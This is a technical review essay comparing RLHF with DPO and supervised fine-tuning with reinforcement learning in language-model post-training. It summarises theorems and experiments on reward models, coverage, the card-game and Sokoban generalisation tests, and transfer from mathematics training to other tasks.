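RLHF and DPO can start from the same comparisons, but RLHF also trains a reward model and uses it to score new responses from the policy. Neither extra step involves new human judgements, so the reward model can lose information from the comparisons but can't add any, even when it scores new responses. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF nevertheless tends to produce better models.

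### When both routes lead to the same policy

Swamy and colleagues first prove that under ideal conditions the extra steps make no difference. The proof uses the fact that any policy can double as a reward model, if the log-probability it gives to a whole response serves as the score:

r(y) = log π(y | x)

Suppose the reward model has to take this form, and both methods choose from the same set of policies. Suppose also that there is no reference policy, and that the reinforcement-learning step includes a bonus for randomness (entropy) so that the policy does not collapse onto one answer. The argument then has three steps:

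1. Direct training finds the policy π̂ whose scores best predict the comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model.
2. Reward-model training looks for the score function that best predicts the same comparisons. The candidates and the loss are the same, so it finds log π̂.
3. Reinforcement learning with the entropy bonus gives each response a probability proportional to e^r. Since r is log π̂, this is π̂ again.

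For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and judges prefer A 75% of the time. Direct training gives A a probability of 75%. A reward model scores A higher than B by log 3, or about 1.1 points, and reinforcement learning then makes A three times as likely as B, which also gives A a probability of 75%.

A second theorem adds the reference policy and shows that RLHF and DPO return the same policy if the best possible solutions are in the policy class. Both results hold for any number of comparisons, whichever responses they include, but require exact optimisation and a reward model and policy that can represent the same set of score functions.

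### Testing the obvious explanations

To find out which condition fails in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data of Stiennon and colleagues. They used DPO for every policy so that differences between optimisers could not affect the result. Offline DPO learned from the human comparisons. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. The reward model had the same starting point and training data as the offline policy, with one extra layer to output a score.

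With GPT-4o as the judge and the same number of gradient steps for both methods, online DPO won by about 10 to 12 percentage points. Online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human data, and improved it more than a second pass over the original comparisons did. Swamy and colleagues then considered several explanations.

**Better regularisation.** Offline methods may be worse at keeping the policy near its reference model. But both methods here used the same penalty, and earlier attempts to add an on-policy KL penalty to DPO closed only part of the gap.

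Extra on-policy samples might make a good policy easier to find, even if they contain no new information. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO, and the win rate barely changed. This is evidence against a benefit from more samples, but it does not show what would happen with none.

A reward model might make better use of varied training data, such as comparisons between responses from many different models. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset from the SFT model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy, but when it started from the SFT model, it only roughly matched offline DPO. They expected the second result because the reward model was relabelling the same kind of summaries. That result also suggests that part of online DPO's usual lead comes from replacing other models'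 summaries with the policy's own.

**Better generalisation.** An ordinary reward model predicted held-out comparisons more accurately than one built from a policy's log-probabilities, and adding DPO's reference policy made the log-probability model even less accurate. The ranking was the same when each reward model chose the best of N summaries, including summaries from a policy that had moved away from the original data. These results don't explain why the ordinary reward model was more accurate even on familiar data.

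### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a generation-verification gap, meaning that it is easier to judge whether a response is good than to write a good one. In a maze, for instance, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy must select the right turn at every junction.

Neural networks may need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to represent both. If so, reward-model training will tend to find a simple rule for judging responses. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal under some simple rule, while DPO searches all policies. A theorem shows that restricting direct training to this smaller set would give the same result as RLHF, if the set's policies can be represented exactly. The only known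 practical way to impose this restriction is to train a reward model first.

This also explains how two equivalent classes can differ in difficulty. To choose the next token, a policy has to account for every way the response could continue. Turning a reward into a policy therefore requires solving a planning problem, and DPO has to learn the solution from the comparisons.

In support, Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at choosing summaries as one of the same size. They also removed the gap in difficulty in two ways:

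- They asked for two-word summaries, which leave almost no planning to do. Online DPO improved the offline policy's win rate by about one percentage point at most.
- They replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words of a reference summary appear in the same order. A perfect judge would have to know the reference summary, and could then simply write it out. Online DPO brought no improvement, although a second pass of offline DPO brought a small one, so the policy had not reached its limit.

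If online training kept a large lead on tasks where judging is as hard as writing, that would cast serious doubt on the explanation. The explanation also predicts that the lead will disappear with enough comparisons, because the data would then determine the best policy without a reward model. In the experiments, the lead stayed roughly constant as the researchers varied the amount of data. They conclude that even the full dataset is far too small. That may be right, but they could have explained a shrinking lead just as easily, so the result does little to test the explanation.

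Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, challenge one part of the explanation. They prove that a reward computed from a policy's log-probabilities can perfectly separate correct responses from incorrect ones even if the policy can barely write a correct one. This reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed since the start of training. The probability of a correct response could rise from one in a billion to under three in a billion, which could be enough to separate it from incorrect ones.

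They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but generally thought to be hard to find. After a Pythia policy with a billion parameters was trained on correct and incorrect routes, its log-probabilities identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model. Yet the policy could not generate a single correct route. So having to learn to generate answers does not by itself make a policy bad at judging them.

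Razin and colleagues instead blame the policy's reliance on particular words. Raising a policy's score for one response may leave its score for a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it, whereas an ordinary reward model works from an internal representation that paraphrases tend to share. In tests with six models of up to 8 billion parameters, ordinary reward models were more robust when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses. But when the subject changed to mathematics or code, the policies' implicit rewards did as well or better. A separate reward model therefore does not protect against every kind of distribution shift.

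This account might also explain the ROUGE-L result, since sensitivity to exact words doesn't hurt when the reward counts exact words. It makes the lower accuracy of implicit reward models weak evidence that reinforcement learning benefits from a smaller search, though it doesn't rule that idea out.

### How quickly probability moves

The equivalence theorem applies when training finds the exact optimum. Real training stops earlier, so speed matters too. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) identify two things that help a policy move towards better responses. These are sampling from the current policy and using a "negative gradient", an update that explicitly lowers the probability of bad responses, as DPO and most reinforcement learning do. SFT also lowers the probability of alternatives, but without regard to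 their quality.

They connect both ingredients to mode-seeking, the tendency of reverse KL to concentrate on some of the good responses. Their formulas for a single training step show what this means when each response has its own adjustable score. With p as the current probability, q as the target and a step size of one, the change in log p, before rescaling, is

forward KL: q − p

reverse KL: p · [ log(q/p) + KL(p ‖ q) ]

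Suppose a policy can produce two good responses and one bad one. The target gives the good responses equal probability and the bad one almost none.

| Response | Start | Target | After one forward step | After one reverse step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, already common | 45% | 49.5% | 52% | 76% |
| Good, less common | 10% | 49.5% | 16% | 11% |
| Bad | 45% | 1% | 32% | 13% |

After the reverse step, 87% of responses are good, compared with 68% after the forward step. Almost all of the extra probability goes to the response that was already common, even though the target weights both good responses equally. With enough steps, both methods would reach the target. The reverse method produces good responses sooner, but with less variety along the way.

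To see when each ingredient matters, Tajwar and colleagues trained language models on artificial preferences about length, where they knew the true reward.

| Preferred responses | How common they were at the start | On-policy sampling | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shortest | Rare | Helped | Helped |
| The shortest, with mostly short responses in the comparisons | Rare | Helped, with larger gaps | Helped |
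| Closest to average length | Common | Little effect | Little effect |

When good responses were rare, DPO on fresh samples from the policy did best, so DPO and fresh sampling complemented each other. When good responses were common, all the methods performed similarly. DPO also improved the policy more than SFT on only the preferred responses did, both on AlpacaFarm and on UltraFeedback, a larger collection of comparisons between responses from stronger models. Fresh samples helped on AlpacaFarm as well.

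These findings complement Swamy and colleagues' explanation more than they compete with it. Both arms of their experiment used DPO, so both had a negative gradient, and it cannot explain the gap between them. On-policy sampling could explain some of the gap.

Lambert describes a side effect of DPO in which both responses in a pair become less likely. Tajwar and colleagues saw this in a small Pythia model trained on AlpacaFarm, where the lost probability went to responses outside the dataset. In a larger Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback, DPO made the preferred responses more likely. They attribute the difference to the larger model and the greater contrast between the responses in each UltraFeedback pair. In both cases, SFT on the preferred responses also made the rejected ones more likely.

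### Responses that the comparisons leave out

Moving probability to responses outside the dataset can help or hurt, depending on what those responses are like. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem in terms of coverage. Suppose the reference policy writes each of two summaries about half the time and almost never writes a third. Judges like the first two equally, and the comparisons don't include the third.

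DPO's loss depends only on the relative probability the policy gives the two summaries in a pair. A policy that gives them 50% each has the same loss as one that gives them 5% each and the third summary 90%. RLHF calculates its KL penalty on the policy's own responses, so the third summary affects the penalty as soon as the policy starts generating it. If the reference policy gave that summary a probability of one in a million, the second policy would have a KL divergence of about 12. The penalty would rule out that policy unless the reward model gave the third summary a very high score.

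Song and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which DPO's implicit rewards are accurate on average for responses from the reference policy. Even then, if the reference policy gives some response a probability of zero, DPO can return a policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite. To guarantee a good result, DPO needs the reference policy to cover every response that any candidate policy might produce. RLHF needs this only for candidate policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/β, where R bounds the absolute value of the reward model's scores and β is the strength of the KL penalty.

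The RLHF guarantee is still fairly weak. A policy can have a modest average divergence and yet make certain responses vastly more likely than before, and the reward model may be wrong about those responses. Because a language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability, the bound for DPO is more likely in practice to be enormous than infinite.

Song and colleagues' experiments suggest that coverage explains part of the gap. Their method, HyPO, extends DPO with a KL penalty computed on fresh samples, which it doesn't score. On Reddit summaries, this raised the win rate from 42% to 46% for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and from 44% to 51% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. HyPO still did worse than RLHF, and they suggest that the reward model generalising better might explain the rest of the gap.

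*Beyond RLHF* (2025) has a similar comparison on the same task, with GPT-4 judging summaries against human references:

| Training | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.3% | 55.6% |
| Direct training on comparisons, with a KL penalty on fresh samples | 49.1% | 59.0% |
| Supervised fitting to reward-model scores (REBEL) | 71.0% | 82.5% |
| RLHF | 72.0% | 82.0% |

The penalty added 2 to 3 percentage points, whereas methods with a reward model were more than 20 points ahead. The similar results for REBEL and RLHF suggest that the reward model matters more here than the choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm.

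The paper's theory combines coverage with the difference in difficulty between judging responses and writing them. Ignoring constants, the error bound for direct training is C · log|Π| / n, where C measures how poorly the data cover the target policy's responses, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of comparisons. For a method close to RLHF, the bound is (log|Π| + C′ · log|R|) / n, where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and C′ is the corresponding coverage constant, no larger than C. If both constants are 10, log|Π| is 1,000 and log|R| is 100, the bounds are 10,000/n and 2,000/n. Poor coverage raises the second bound less because C′ multiplies only log|R|, which the theory assumes is smaller than log|Π|.

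### When DPO beats RLHF

A simple reward is an advantage only if the reward model can represent it. The original equivalence proof assumed that policies and reward models were equally expressive, but developers often make them very different sizes. OpenAI's 2022 work on instruction following, for example, paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when the policy class, the reward model class or both are too weak, even with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation.

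| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the optimum? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO are equally good |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and can be better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and can be better |
| No | No | Equal if the classes match; otherwise either can win |

In the second row, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best available policy. DPO fits the comparisons as closely as it can, which may produce a worse policy. Fresh samples do not always fix this, since the proof includes a case where a sophisticated form of online DPO also performs worse than RLHF. In the third row, DPO avoids the errors of an inadequate reward model. When the reward and policy classes are both too weak but match each other, online DPO can outperform both RLHF and standard DPO.

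Shi and colleagues reproduced these patterns by training GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on safety preferences. They weakened the policy by freezing half its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than DPO when only the policy was weakened, but worse when only the reward model was. It also did worse when both were weakened, which they attribute to the poor quality of that particular reward model.

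They also show how the methods can differ when both can represent the right answer but data are limited. In their example, a response has two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only k out of d features. A reward model can exploit this simplicity, and its error is at most of order √(k · log d / n). DPO has to learn a value for the first token that also accounts for what might follow it. That value can involve all d features, and DPO's error is at least of order d/n.

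With 10,000 features, of which 10 matter, and 20,000 comparisons, the formulas give about 0.07 for the reward model and 0.5 for DPO, leaving out constants. But DPO's figure, d/n, falls faster as data increase. The two are equal at about 1.1 million comparisons, and beyond that the result no longer shows an advantage for the reward model. This is an example of the mechanism Swamy and colleagues propose, and it fits their prediction that the advantage depends on limited data. In a test with 1,000 to 9,000 real comparisons, the reward model's lead over DPO's implicit reward also appeared as the dataset got smaller.

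### What carries over to demonstrations

Most of this work compares ways of using preferences after SFT. In their main experiments, Swamy and colleagues and Song and colleagues start every method from an SFT model, so the results don't show whether preferences are better than more demonstrations. Tajwar and colleagues come closer to testing this because they include SFT on preferred responses. But those responses came from the comparison data, and a human expert or stronger model might have supplied much better ones.

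One theorem by Swamy and colleagues applies directly to demonstrations. It concerns SPIN, a form of self-play that treats each demonstration as the preferred response and the policy's own sample as the rejected one. In a simplified version of SPIN, with a linear loss in place of the usual logistic one, the average update is identical to that of SFT, even though SPIN adds on-policy data and a negative gradient.

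Pushing down every sample equally has no effect on average. For example, a policy might complete "It is" with "grey" 60% of the time. When it samples "grey", the update lowers that word's score by 0.4. In the other 40% of cases, pushing down a different word raises the score of "grey" by 0.6. Each effect averages 0.24, so they cancel. A negative gradient helps only if it treats some samples differently from others, for example by using a reward model to pick out the bad ones.

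Demonstrations have an advantage when the policy rarely writes the good response. In the formulas of Tajwar and colleagues, the reverse-KL update has the response's current probability as a factor, so it promotes rare responses slowly. If the only good response starts at 1% and the target is 98%, one reverse-KL step raises it to about 1.2%, while one forward-KL step raises it to 6.6%. SFT can take the forward step if an expert supplies the response, whereas an online method has to wait for the policy to produce it. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes the same limit for online preference optimisation, which it describes as reshaping a model's existing behaviour more than expanding it.

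## A card game with changed rules: does supervised training only memorise?

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a card game and a street-navigation task under one set of rules, then tested it under another. Their rewards depended on correctness, so the result concerns learning from verifiers rather than from human preferences.

### One hand under two rules

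In the card game, the model receives four playing cards and has to combine their values into a formula that equals 24, using each card once. The prompt states what the face cards are worth. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one face card.

With the hand ace, 3, king, 6, the training rule gives the values 1, 3, 10 and 6, and one solution is (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) = 24. Under the test rule the king is worth 13, so that formula is illegal. A correct answer is now (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 = 24. The model has to use the changed sentence in the prompt and calculate with card values above 10, which never came up in training. A wrong answer could come from failing at either.

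In another version of the game, the model sees pictures of the cards. With this version, Chu and colleagues also tested a purely visual change by training the model on black suits and testing it on red ones.

In the navigation task, the model follows directions through real streets, which are described in text or shown in photographs. It uses compass words such as "north" for turns in training, but has to use "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right" in the test. To test the effect of a visual change, the researchers trained the model on routes in New York and tested it on 18 routes in nine cities around the world.

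### More SFT against reinforcement learning

The researchers first trained the base model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, with a round of SFT, then trained it further in two separate ways with equal compute. One arm used more SFT on correct answers, which *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out did not include long written reasoning. The other used PPO. In the card game, a program checked each formula, reported errors to the model, and allowed up to five attempts. A correct formula earned 5 points, a legal formula with the wrong total lost 1, and most illegal formulas lost 2 or 3.

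These are the scores, in per cent, under the changed conditions:

| Change at test time | After the first SFT | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New direction words, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New direction words, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
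| New cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The card scores count a hand as solved if any attempt succeeds. For the new direction words, the scores are the share of steps that were correct, and getting a step right is much easier than finishing a route. With photographs, neither method completed more than 1% of routes. The figures for new cities match 3, 2 and 14 routes out of 18. If those are the counts, the drop after SFT is one route.

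Under the training rules, reinforcement learning gained 15.3 percentage points in the text card game and 15.0 in text navigation, according to a tally in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025). In the card game, less than a quarter of that gain carried over to the new card values. SFT also did well under the training rules, except when the cards were shown as pictures, where it never got much beyond 30% in any setting Chu and colleagues tried.

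The gain on new card values also grew with the number of attempts allowed per hand. With the same compute, it was 0.5 points with one attempt, 3.0 with five and 6.0 with ten. A model that can try again after an error message can recover from a misread rule. The SFT model had no practice at this because its training examples were single correct answers.

To check whether that was the problem, Chu and colleagues ran SFT on traces that included mistakes and the program's error messages. Performance on the new card values still fell. They concluded that the memorisation comes from SFT itself rather than the data, and *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) cites the same test as evidence that the training objective is at fault. But only the attempts varied in these traces. Face cards were worth 10 in all of them, so the test doesn't show whether the loss or the unchanging rule was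 the cause.

The example prompts in the appendix also contradict themselves. They give the new card values at the top, but their formatting instructions still count face cards as 10. This may be only a mistake in the figures, but if the models saw the same text, the test encouraged them to use the old rule.

Without the opening round of SFT, every reinforcement learning run on the text card game failed, because the base model produced long, rambling responses from which the program could not extract an answer. In one example, the model started writing a Python program to search for the solution. Reinforcement learning also failed to restore performance when it started from a model that had been through far too much SFT. The "RL" in the slogan therefore means reinforcement learning after a moderate amount of SFT.

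### Following the whole SFT run

Jin and colleagues studied what happened during SFT. They repeated the text card game with the same Llama model and with Qwen-2.5-7B, saved checkpoints (copies of the model) throughout training, and tested them under both rules.

Llama had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50. Its success on the new card values peaked at checkpoint 140 and had roughly halved by checkpoint 1,100, while its success on the training rule kept rising. An earlier paper from the same group, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), gives the scores on the new values:

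| Model | Best SFT checkpoint | End of SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |

The test had 234 hands, so Llama solved 41, then 21, then 36. Qwen's total fell by only six and then recovered fully. The researchers picked the best checkpoint by its score on the new rule. Each score has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the highest of many will tend to overstate the checkpoint's true performance. That selection could account for Qwen's small decline, but not for Llama's. In another Llama run, success on the new values fell from 16.2% at checkpoint 100 to 4.7% at checkpoint 1,200, while success on the training rule rose from 25% to 76%.

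The usual loss curves don't show the peak, because loss on held-out hands under the training rule keeps falling after it. Loss on correct answers under the new rule is also misleading, because it starts to rise while accuracy is still improving. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the model becoming less likely to convert a king to 13, but better at finding a formula when it does. Detecting the peak therefore requires some test hands with a changed rule. More ordinary validation data may not help much. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) improved results by less than one percentage point when they chose checkpoints by the answers they generated instead of by validation loss, and could not establish a gain over keeping the last checkpoint.

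Jin and colleagues then started reinforcement learning from many different SFT checkpoints. This table shows part of the run for Qwen, using GRPO:

| SFT checkpoint | Training rule: before → after | New rule: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1% → 20.6% | 19.7% → 16.7% |
| 300 | 32.1% → 32.9% | 17.5% → 13.3% |
| 500 | 32.1% → 32.9% | 15.4% → 18.4% |
| 800 | 46.6% → 47.7% | 14.1% → 19.7% |
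| 1,100 | 57.3% → 63.3% | 13.7% → 16.2% |
| 1,500 | 61.1% → 67.5% | 14.1% → 7.7% |

Many of these differences are within the margin of error, but the pattern across checkpoints is very consistent. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new rule when it started from any of the eight checkpoints between 400 and 1,100, and reduced it when it started from any of the other eight. For Llama with PPO, it helped when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, where the SFT model solved roughly 40% to 80% of hands under the training rule. Jin and colleagues attribute this pattern to reinforcement learning's need for a mix of successes and failures.

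This finding complicates the advice to stop SFT early. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which early checkpoints were better starting points for reinforcement learning, but in the card game, checkpoint 100 was too early.

Jin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly restores ability lost late in SFT, and rarely does better than the best earlier checkpoint. The table's results on the new rule alone fit this conclusion. But under the training rule, the Qwen model solved only 20% of hands at checkpoint 100, while the model trained with reinforcement learning from checkpoint 800 solved 48%. The two scored the same on the new values, so stopping early would not have produced both of the later model's scores.

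Jin and colleagues also looked for the cause in the model's weights. A weight matrix can be split into directions (its singular vectors) and a strength for each direction (its singular values). Resetting the strengths to their values at an earlier checkpoint made almost no difference under either rule. Resetting the directions changed performance much more, and for some layers of Llama it restored part of the lost skill. When they stopped SFT from rotating the most important directions, Llama solved 11.5% of hands under the new rule at checkpoint 800, compared with 6.0% after ordinary SFT, and did slightly better on the training rule as well. By checkpoint 1,200 the figures had fallen to 7.7% and 4.7%. The method slows the loss but does not prevent it, and they call it preliminary.

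### Changing the demonstrations

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, changed the training data but not the SFT loss. They ran experiments with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, the changed rule renames the moves, so "up" might become "1" or "A".

With ordinary demonstrations, Lin and colleagues saw the same pattern as before. Performance under changed instructions rose briefly during SFT and then usually fell to almost nothing. They suspected that the models had stopped using the part of the prompt that never varied. To test this, they built "fake" versions of each task, in which the prompt contained a new rule but the program scored answers by the old one, so a model that followed the prompt would fail.

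Llama solved 71% of card hands under the training rule, none when the face cards were worth 5, and 68% in the fake version. In Sokoban it scored 92%, 0% and 90%. The models could still play both games, but they played by the old rule even when the prompt gave a new one. Qwen was an exception in the card game. It solved about a quarter of hands when the face cards were worth 5 or 7, and only 1% in the fake version, so ignoring the new rule does not explain its failures.

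Lin and colleagues then varied the rules in the training prompts. For Sokoban, each example gave the four moves random names. For the card game, the face cards took several sets of values, such as 7, 8 and 9. Separately, they replaced the bare answers with written reasoning. This table gives Llama's success rates in the card game:

| Training | Training rule | Faces worth 5 | Faces worth 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
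|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| SFT, answers, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT, written reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
| SFT, written reasoning, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

In the card game, varied prompts only partly resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported, so Lin and colleagues' claim that they resolve them is too strong. Varied rules helped greatly when face cards were worth 5, but on the original test, with values of 11 to 13, they raised Llama's success only to 6%. Written reasoning raised success much more on that test, even when the training rule never changed. It probably helps with the unfamiliar arithmetic, since the model can try several combinations before it answers.

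Sokoban shows the opposite weakness. Varying the names alone raised Llama's score on the renamed moves from 0% to 85–91%, while written reasoning alone reached only 21–43%. Using both scored at least 95%. On the hardest boards, which had a larger grid and a second box, the combination solved 30%, compared with 8% for ordinary SFT.

SFT with both changes beat reinforcement learning on nearly every test, the main exception being Llama with five cards. But the comparison was uneven. The written reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that had already been through reinforcement learning on the same task, with its wrong answers removed. SFT passed on what that model had learned, so the experiment does not show that demonstrations could have replaced reinforcement learning altogether. Lin and colleagues also report no reinforcement learning on varied prompts, and their reinforcement-learning baseline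 for Llama in Sokoban scored only 43% even under the training rules. Like Jin and colleagues, they selected checkpoints by scores that included the changed conditions.

Lin and colleagues also penalised changes in the weights, to test whether SFT fails because it moves the model too far from its starting point. In the card game, a light penalty raised Llama's success from 0% to 17% when face cards were worth 5, and its score in the fake version fell from 68% to zero. But success on the training rule dropped from 71% to 56%, and heavier penalties reduced it to as little as 15%. In Sokoban, the heaviest penalty raised success on the renamed moves to between 48% and 67%, but lowered success under the training rules by 15 points. Keeping the model close to its starting point preserved some attention to the prompt, but also prevented it from learning the task well.

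### Loss, prompt or checkpoint?

The unchanging prompt is the best-supported cause of the worst failures. In Chu and colleagues' navigation task, more SFT cut the share of correct steps from 81% to 1%, which would be surprising if the model had only become worse at navigating. In one of their examples of overfitting, a model answers "northwest" when the prompt allows only "left" and "right". The same error appeared in the fake Sokoban tests, where varied prompts largely fixed it.

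In the card game, leaving out the reasoning hurt more than keeping the training rule fixed. Llama scored only 6% on the original rule change after training on demonstrations with bare answers, even when the training rules varied. It scored 86% after training on demonstrations with written reasoning and a fixed rule.

SFT appeared to make the model worse because the comparison used a late checkpoint. An earlier one would have shown an improvement. But even the best checkpoint scores under 20% on the new card values, so the choice of checkpoint accounts for much less of the shortfall than the demonstrations do.

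The contribution of the loss is harder to isolate. The same SFT loss produced scores of 0% and 89% with different data, so it does not force a model to memorise. But it penalises correct answers that the demonstrations leave out, such as 10 × 3 × 1 − 6 for the hand above, whereas a checking program would reward them. Jin and colleagues think this is why reinforcement learning can repair the damage.

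Neither training signal, though, favours reading a rule that never changes during training. A policy that always counts a king as 10 can earn full reward in reinforcement learning and reach the lowest possible SFT loss. If reinforcement learning still preserves rule-reading, a likely reason is that it trains on the model's own answers and so changes its existing behaviour less, as research on forgetting also suggests.

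The original claim therefore holds for a developer whose demonstrations are narrow and give only answers, and who does not test the model under changed rules. In that case, long SFT is risky and a later round of reinforcement learning can help. The claim does not hold for SFT in general. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that SFT could match reinforcement learning in mathematics when it used as many sampled solutions as reinforcement learning did.

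Neither reply explains the visual results, because both used only text. When Chu and colleagues changed the suits from black to red, the rule in the prompt stayed the same, but more SFT lowered the score by 10 points. They suggest that SFT fitted the many reasoning tokens in each answer at the expense of the few that identify the cards, whereas reinforcement learning specifically penalised misreading a card. SFT also did poorly with pictures under the training conditions, so poor card recognition is a more natural explanation than memorised rules.

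## Training on mathematics and testing on everything else

Researchers changed only one rule in the card game, but developers often face a wider shift. They train a model on mathematics because a program can check the answers, and then people use it to write code, answer science questions or draft emails. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models on such tasks. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually also improved at other tasks, whereas SFT models often became worse at tasks that need little reasoning, such as following formatting instructions.

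Those models differed in size, data and much else, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison, starting from Qwen3-14B-Base and using the same mathematics problems for every method. For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct final answers. One SFT model learned from solutions with long written reasoning, and another from solutions without it. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO and rewarded the model's own correct answers. These are the scores in per cent:

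| Test | Before training | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, no long reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
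| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

SFT on long reasoning nearly matched reinforcement learning in mathematics and science, but it lowered the model's IFEval score by 27 points. The model also scored only 2% on HaluEval, probably because it answered in a form that the scoring program can't read. The test requires a "yes" or a "no", so guessing should score about 50%. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, the same base model's HaluEval score rose from 55% to 76% after one pass through similar data.

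Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index that divides a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain in mathematics. The index can mislead, and the individual scores are more informative. On other reasoning tasks, the index is 742% for SFT without long reasoning and 80% for reinforcement learning. The SFT figure is so high because that model barely improved at mathematics and its planning score started very low.

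They attribute the losses to SFT changing the model more than reinforcement learning does. On IFEval prompts, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.283 for SFT without long reasoning and 0.019 for reinforcement learning. In one example, a user asks for a resignation email, and the SFT model's response is full of words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that belong in a mathematics solution. A measure of change in the model's internal representations fits this explanation less well. On tasks that need little reasoning, the measure was 38.2 for SFT with long reasoning and 36.9 for reinforcement learning, although their scores on those tasks were far apart.

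### A dip followed by a recovery

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* attributes some of these failures to stopping training too early. The researchers trained the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems, each with one long reasoning trace from the same teacher, Qwen3-32B. A program had checked that each trace reached the correct answer. They trained for eight epochs (passes through the data), or 640 updates, and tested the model along the way. The scores in this table are averages over three runs.

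| Updates | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval | Tokens per LiveCodeBench answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 800 |
| 20 | 24.3% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 14,700 |
| 80 (one epoch) | 48.3% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% | 18,800 |
| 320 | 61.3% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 65.9% | 13,400 |
| 640 | 66.0% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% | 12,600 |

After 20 updates, the model had learned to reason at length, but its IFEval responses averaged 28,300 tokens against a limit of 32,768, so many must have hit the limit before reaching an answer. In an example from update 40, the model repeatedly describes its equation for a geometry problem as intractable, but continues until it reaches the limit. By update 640, it solves the same problem by a second method, compares the results and finds its arithmetic mistake.

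Programming and science scores had recovered by the end of the first epoch, but instruction following took until about the fourth. In separate one-epoch runs, the IFEval score fell to 54.3%, or with a lower learning rate to 40.5%, close to the 42% that Huan and colleagues found. Too little training is therefore a credible explanation for much of the loss they found. But instruction following did not recover in every model. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B improved from 8% to 44% on LiveCodeBench while its IFEval score fell from 55% to 42%.

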